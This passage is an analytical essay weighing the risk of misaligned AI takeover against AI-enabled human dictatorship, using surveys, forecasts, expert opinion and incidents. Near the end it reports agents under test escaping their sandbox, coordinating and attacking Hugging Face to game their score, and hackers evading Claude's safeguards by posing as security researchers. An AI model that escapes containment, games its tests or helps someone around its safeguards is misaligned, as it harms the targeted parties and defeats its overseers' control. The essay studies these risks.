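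The starting point therefore matters a lot. Garfinkel had the impression that some people start near 50 percent. He noted that very worried people sometimes ask how the world would look different if AI wasn't going to kill everyone, as though others needed evidence to lower the probability. He and others tend to start low and want arguments for raising it. If the available evidence doubles the odds, someone who starts at 50 percent ends at 67, and someone who starts at 1 percent ends at 2. There is no agreed way to choose between these starting points. A founder effect could influence which one people adopt, since a newcomer whose friends all talk as if disaster were the default may start high without ever hearing an argument for it.

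There are also reasons not to start with too low a probability. In the same discussion, Bostrom warns that when an analysis gives a catastrophe a tiny probability, the chance that the analysis contains a hidden flaw may be much larger. Suppose an analysis puts the probability at one in a million but has a 1 percent chance of being badly wrong, in which case the probability is 5 percent. The overall probability is then about one in 2,000, or 500 times the original figure. That is still far below 10 percent, so possible flaws in reassuring arguments can't justify that much worry by themselves.

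Human takeover with AI is also hard to analyse, but people may worry about it less because the long record of ordinary coups makes it seem somewhat clearer. If so, they may be too reassured, since the plotters in all those coups needed human soldiers.

### Sceptics have causes too

A critic who uses this argument against worried people has to apply it to people who aren't worried too. When most academics dismissed alignment, a young professor had professional reasons to dismiss it as well. Engineers at AI companies earn their living by building the systems that people worry about. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions about the near future, where the safest guess is often that nothing dramatic will happen.

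Their testimony can be as uninformative as anyone else's. Suppose forecasters with that habit have a 90 percent chance of calling an unprecedented catastrophe unlikely if it is unlikely, and an 80 percent chance if it isn't. Someone who put the catastrophe at 50 percent should lower her estimate only to 47 percent after hearing them call it unlikely.

If both sides' views are suspect, the argument may prove too much. In *The Archimedean Urge*, Amia Srinivasan explains that analytic philosophers have mostly seen little point in discoveries about where beliefs come from, because all beliefs depend on accidents such as when and where a person was born. She describes a split between intellectuals who want to trace the history of every belief and those who think there is nothing to learn from it. If an accidental origin were enough to discredit a belief, people would also have to give up their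 belief in debunking arguments, which they happened to learn from some teacher or book.

Vavova avoids this by rejecting a stricter rule, under which people must give up a belief unless they have independent reason to think they are not mistaken. Nobody could meet that demand for everything they believe. Under her own rule, an accidental origin doesn't count against a belief until someone has specific evidence that it makes errors likely. So a critic who says that researchers fear takeover because they read Yudkowsky also needs evidence that reading Yudkowsky makes people misjudge risks. A sceptic's opponents need the same sort of evidence about superforecasters.

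The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 discussion between worried experts and sceptics is about as close as AI safety has come to Cohen's situation. Each side came to understand the other's case, yet the worried experts' median estimate of the risk ended at 20 percent and the sceptics' at 0.12 percent. Elga's view implies that neither side had to change its estimate if they were correctly applying different standards for judging theoretical arguments. He gives the example of a woman whose parents tossed a coin to decide whether to give her a drug that makes belief in God seem more plausible. He thinks she may end up keeping that belief and considering herself lucky. Otherwise, he argues, no reasonable person could discover that chance had determined how she judges things.

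Vavova's test is more demanding. A participant who had considered the two groups equally good at judging such risks would have evidence that at least one group had made a serious error, and she couldn't assume it was the other one. It is unclear how far she should move her estimate. The ordinary average of 20 and 0.12 percent is about 10 percent, while averaging the log-odds gives about 1.7 percent. The first figure would bring her much closer to the worried group, while most of that group would consider the second small.

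White has argued that any force such discoveries have comes from disagreement alone. If he is right, a theory about Yudkowsky's influence adds no reason for doubt beyond the gap between 20 and 0.12 percent. Vavova replies that a bias everyone shared would still be a reason for doubt, even though no disagreement would reveal it. A belief's history can also help locate an error, as in her example of the charismatic philosopher at Harvard. The complaints about deference in McLean's interviews are some independent evidence against the worried side, but nobody seems to have asked the sceptics who they admire.

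Someone who loses a reason for a high estimate should return to the estimate she held before she had that reason. If the outsider in the Bayesian example went from 10 to 50 percent because the community agreed, then learned that its agreement was worthless as evidence, she should go back to 10 percent, not to 0.1 percent. She should go below 10 percent only if the community was more likely to agree when C was false than when it was true. Someone who puts the risk of takeover at one in a thousand because they decided the fear came from science fiction still has to give a separate reason for that number.

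## Grounds for the weighting that do not depend on its origin

A newcomer to AI risk who has never read Yudkowsky or Bostrom, and who gives no weight to the opinions of anyone they influenced, might still give misaligned takeover half of the risk or more. That depends on whether she finds the arguments convincing, what people outside the AI safety community think, and what AI systems have already done.

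### An adversary that keeps trying

The best direct argument for weighting takeover heavily starts from how hard it is to ruin civilisation for good. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europeans within a few years, and Europe recovered. The Second World War killed about 3 percent of the people alive, yet by the late 1950s most of the countries that fought in it were richer than before the war. Such recoveries are possible partly because plagues don't deliberately target survivors and wars usually end when one side surrenders.

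An adversary that wanted everyone dead or powerless would look for survivors, work out why its last plan failed, and try again. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeded would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. An adversary that learned from its failures would do better.

A misaligned AI with long-term goals would have a reason to keep acting against humans for as long as they stood in its way. Few people would have such a reason. Terrorists who want everyone dead are rare and find it hard to recruit, while rulers want subjects, soldiers and taxpayers. If that is right, most disasters leave survivors who can rebuild, and takeover accounts for most of the lasting ruin. The commenter who replied to Christiano that takeover made up more than three quarters of the risk reasoned roughly this way. The argument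 doesn't depend on a fast takeoff or on trusting the founders.

Persistence alone doesn't guarantee that an adversary will succeed, though. After failing to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984, the Irish Republican Army said that it only had to be lucky once, while she would have to be lucky always, but it never killed her. A failed attack warns the defenders, who can then switch off the AI system or stop building others like it. Repeated attempts raise the chance of success only if the adversary survives its failures, perhaps because copies are running on computers nobody can find, or because people depend on the system too much to give it up.

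### Human rulers and other lasting pressures

Dictatorships can also last a long time. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, through a terrible famine and the collapse of its main ally. It has needed soldiers, officials and heirs to stay in power, but a ruler with obedient AI might not.

The number of would-be tyrants may not matter much either. A July 2024 page by AI Impacts includes the argument that virtually anyone who suddenly gained unprecedented power might bring about regrettable results. Overall, AI Impacts still favours the emphasis on misaligned takeover. It calls control of the future by malign AI agents plausible but not guaranteed, and thinks the arguments about bad human actors raise the chance of disaster, "but not massively". The page predates Forethought's detailed description of how an AI-enabled coup could work.

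In the persistent-adversary argument, the difference between human and AI rulers is that human rulers usually want other people alive. This matters a great deal for the risk of extinction but less for the rest of the future, especially if MacAskill is right that a misaligned AI would probably leave some humans alive.

Suppose the chance of AI takeover is 20 percent and the chance of a permanent human dictatorship is 10 percent. If a takeover has a 25 percent chance of causing extinction, as Greenblatt guessed, and a dictatorship has a 1 percent chance, takeover accounts for 5 of the 5.1 percentage points of extinction risk, or 98 percent. If permanent rule by either AI or a human dictator counts as a catastrophe, takeover accounts for 20 of the 30 percentage points of risk, or 67 percent. So the argument is a strong reason for the newcomer to put takeover first if she mainly fears extinction,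 but a much weaker one if she also fears permanent misrule.

Lasting damage can happen without an adversary. Nobody wanted to destroy the cod off Newfoundland, but fishing fleets competed for them for decades until the stock collapsed in the early 1990s. It has never returned to its old size. Grace's story about Bob and his business software describes a similar process. Competition lasts as long as there are competitors, and no one can end it by defeating an enemy.

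The argument that AI could be an adversary depends on whether a system will keep pursuing a goal when people try to stop it, and researchers can investigate that by watching what AI systems do. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which sorts the arguments that speakers have made about AI risk, found eight speakers who hold that AI systems are tools with no will of their own, so any danger to civilisation must come from the people who misuse them. But a chess program has no will in that sense either, and it still finds a way around most defences.

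### What machine-learning researchers fear

Most people who publish machine-learning research don't work on AI safety, so their opinions are some check on the safety community's. AI Impacts has surveyed them four times since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newest survey, which was conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. About a tenth of the 19,874 people invited replied, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. This table gives the share of respondents who thought each scenario deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern over the next thirty years.

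| Scenario | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information | 83% |
| People use AI to manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 77% |
| Dangerous groups get powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 69–72% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 69–72% |
| Economic inequality gets worse | 69–72% |
| Powerful AI has the wrong goals | 46% |

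*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported similar results from the 2023 survey, with 73 percent for engineered viruses and other dangerous tools and the same for authoritarian control. The survey also covered eleven traits that some of the best AI systems might have in 2043. The median researcher thought only one of them, taking actions to gain power, was less likely than not.

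As Grace and colleagues acknowledged, respondents could be concerned about a scenario because they thought it likely or because they thought it disastrous, and the survey answers can't separate the two. The answers therefore don't show that the safety community has its priorities backwards, as a newcomer might conclude. For example, a respondent might be certain that dictators will use AI to spy on their citizens and give AI takeover a 10 percent chance. She could reasonably say that the spying deserves more concern over the next thirty years, while also thinking that takeover makes up most of the risk to humanity's whole future.

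Survey estimates of probability don't settle whether misaligned takeover deserves the most weight. In 2023 AI Impacts asked one random group how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 percent and the average was 16.2 percent. It asked another group how likely *human inability to control* future AI was to cause the same thing. The median rose to 10 percent and the average to 19.4 percent, even though the first question already covered that cause.

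Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Taken literally, the averages would give loss of control 120 percent of the total risk. The 2022 survey had the same problem. Mentioning a particular cause probably made disaster easier to imagine, so nobody can use these answers to work out what share of the risk comes from loss of control.

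By December 2024 the median answer to the general question had doubled to 10 percent. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the middle half of the answers ran from 1 to 25 percent. The increase is evidence that researchers now take the total risk more seriously, but people who fear dictators and people who fear rogue AI could have contributed to it equally.

The surveys aren't fully independent of the safety community either, because AI Impacts belongs to it and chose the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in 2023 and complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that four versions of the question all produced medians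 of 5 or 10 percent.

That reply deals with small changes of wording, but all four versions mentioned extinction. Larger changes can have a much bigger effect. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were far lower when the graduates saw the odds of other rare events before answering.

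AI researchers rarely mention extinction when asked an open question about their concerns. In a survey of more than 4,000 of them, only 3 percent were most worried about existential risk, which didn't make the top ten, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Likewise, when Field asked experts about misconceptions, one answered that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". An open question doesn't suggest answers, but it favours problems people already see around them, so a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent can still answer "misinformation".

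So most researchers outside the community don't share its emphasis on takeover, although many of them think the total risk is large. Their disagreement should make the newcomer hesitate before giving takeover most of her concern, but it doesn't give her a better figure for takeover's share of existential risk.

### Panels and forecasters

Researchers who know the most advanced systems well also worry about people concentrating power. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The worries they raised most often were power concentration and rapid progress out of public view. The subject of the interviews may partly explain this,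 because a conversation about companies that automate their own research naturally leads to the question of who will control the results.

The 272 experts that Saeri and colleagues consulted in late 2025 estimated each danger's probability of causing a catastrophe by 2030, which allows a closer comparison.

| Danger | Without new safeguards | With practical, cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|
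| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Centralised power | 18% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |

These figures are much closer together than the 46 and roughly 70 percent in the AI Impacts survey. If the comparison includes only misaligned AI and centralised power, each gets about half. The differences are too small to support a ranking, because the 95 percent confidence interval for centralised power runs from 12 to 25 percent.

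The experts rated only the dangers they had expertise in, so the rows may come from largely different people, and each figure may have the same selection problem as the safety community's. The panel also defined catastrophe so broadly that a centralisation of power could count as one without killing anyone or lasting forever.

Professional forecasters are further removed from the AI safety community. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together superforecasters and experts on various dangers. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction this century was roughly 3 percent, which is the figure Saeri and colleagues cite. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 percent.

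But the superforecasters gave engineered pathogens about a 0.01 percent chance of causing extinction and nuclear war about 0.07 percent. They thought extinction from any cause was very unlikely, yet they rated AI a much more likely cause than the alternatives. This is probably the best outside support for the community's emphasis on AI over other threats to human survival. It doesn't support giving misaligned takeover more weight than human tyranny, because a permanent dictatorship that doesn't kill everyone wouldn't count as extinction.

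*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also warns that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. This bias could inflate estimates of the total risk without changing how people divide it between AI takeover and coups, since expecting powerful AI soon is a reason to fear both.

Support for slowing AI development also doesn't show which danger people fear more, because a slowdown would give governments more time to deal with either. In December 2024, 34 percent of researchers said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic, and the same share said faster progress would, according to Portfolio. Nearly two years later, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted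 to slow or stop the most advanced AI development. The two surveys may have reached different kinds of people.

### Hinton and Bengio

Many of the recent warnings come from people inside AI companies. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10 percent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a figure of at least 10 percent in a series of video interviews that also included former employees of AI companies. These people know the technology well, but several of them work on safety, so their estimates don't show what someone outside the community would think.

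Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are better witnesses. They won the Turing Award in 2018, together with Yann LeCun, for their work on neural networks, and began to warn the public about AI takeover in 2023. They had made their reputations long before, in a different kind of research. Hinton has told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, "doesn't seem unreasonable", according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*

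Neither Hinton nor Bengio discovered the danger alone. In a 2015 conversation with Bostrom, described in The New Yorker, Hinton expected human-level AI to be decades away and feared that political systems would use AI to terrorise people. By 2023 he thought human-level AI might arrive much sooner. He was impressed by the new language models and by the way copies of a digital system can share what each of them learns. Bengio has said he knew the arguments about dangerous AI for years before ChatGPT made him take them seriously.

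So their agreement with the community is partly independent. If hearing the arguments from respected people were enough, both men would have been worried much earlier. They changed their minds because of evidence about how quickly AI was improving, and few people are better placed to judge that.

However, faster progress also makes the fear Hinton expressed in 2015 more urgent. He still warns about both kinds of danger, though he is an expert on only one. LeCun, who shared the prize with Hinton and Bengio and has similar expertise, considers the fear of AI takeover badly mistaken. A newcomer who counts their views as evidence has to count his too.

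### What AI systems have done

Observed behaviour is better evidence than opinion because it doesn't depend on who first thought of the theory. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, the agents escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and the safety group Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation.

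SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and trick it.

This makes several parts of the takeover story more credible. The agents pursued a better score by any means, which their makers hadn't intended. They broke into a company as a step towards that score, as the instrumental convergence thesis would predict. They also cooperated, and they crossed a boundary meant to contain them. Someone who thinks of AI systems as mere tools now has to explain how these ones attacked a company nobody had told them to attack. The newcomer could accept all of this without having read *Superintelligence*.

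The attack is much weaker evidence for the end of the takeover scenario, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity. The agents were taking a test of hacking, so it isn't surprising that they hacked, and trying to beat a test is very different from trying to run the world. The 700 attackers also don't count as 700 separate pieces of evidence, because they were reading one another's messages and presumably ran on the same model or closely related ones.

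METR and Redwood are also part of the safety community. That gives little reason to doubt that the break-in happened, but it could affect judgments about what the agents were trying to achieve.

There is comparable evidence about misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had broken into a small number of them. They got past Claude's safeguards partly by pretending to do legitimate security work. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. According to NDTV, Anthropic and Google have also disclosed attempts to use their models to develop biological weapons.

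The AI in the espionage case did what its users wanted, so the case makes human misuse more credible in much the same way that the July attack makes misaligned takeover more credible. But the gap between stealing secrets and establishing a permanent dictatorship is about as large as the gap between cheating on a test and ruling the world.

To see how such cases might affect the newcomer's estimates, suppose she starts at 10 percent for AI takeover and 10 percent for a lasting human power grab. She judges that something like the July attack was twice as likely if AI systems are going to take over as if they aren't. Her odds on takeover then rise from 1:9 to 2:9, or about 18 percent. If nothing else changes, takeover's share of the two risks rises from 50 to 65 percent. If the espionage campaign also doubles her odds on a human power grab, the share returns to 50 percent.

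The result depends entirely on those factors of two, which she had to guess. She might also decide that the July attack affects both estimates. Hundreds of agents that coordinate an attack would be very useful to a plotter who could direct them, although agents that ignore their instructions might deter him.

Counting incidents is also misleading because they happen where people have already deployed the technology. Companies run large numbers of agents with access to computers, so some agents that exceed their orders will come to light. Armies are experimenting with AI to choose targets, manage supplies and fly drones, but no president commands a robot army yet, so none has had the chance to turn one against a parliament. The absence of such a case is very weak evidence of how a president with a robot army would behave. The rules that armies are writing for these systems are more informative,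 especially on whether a system must refuse an unlawful order and who has the power to change that rule.
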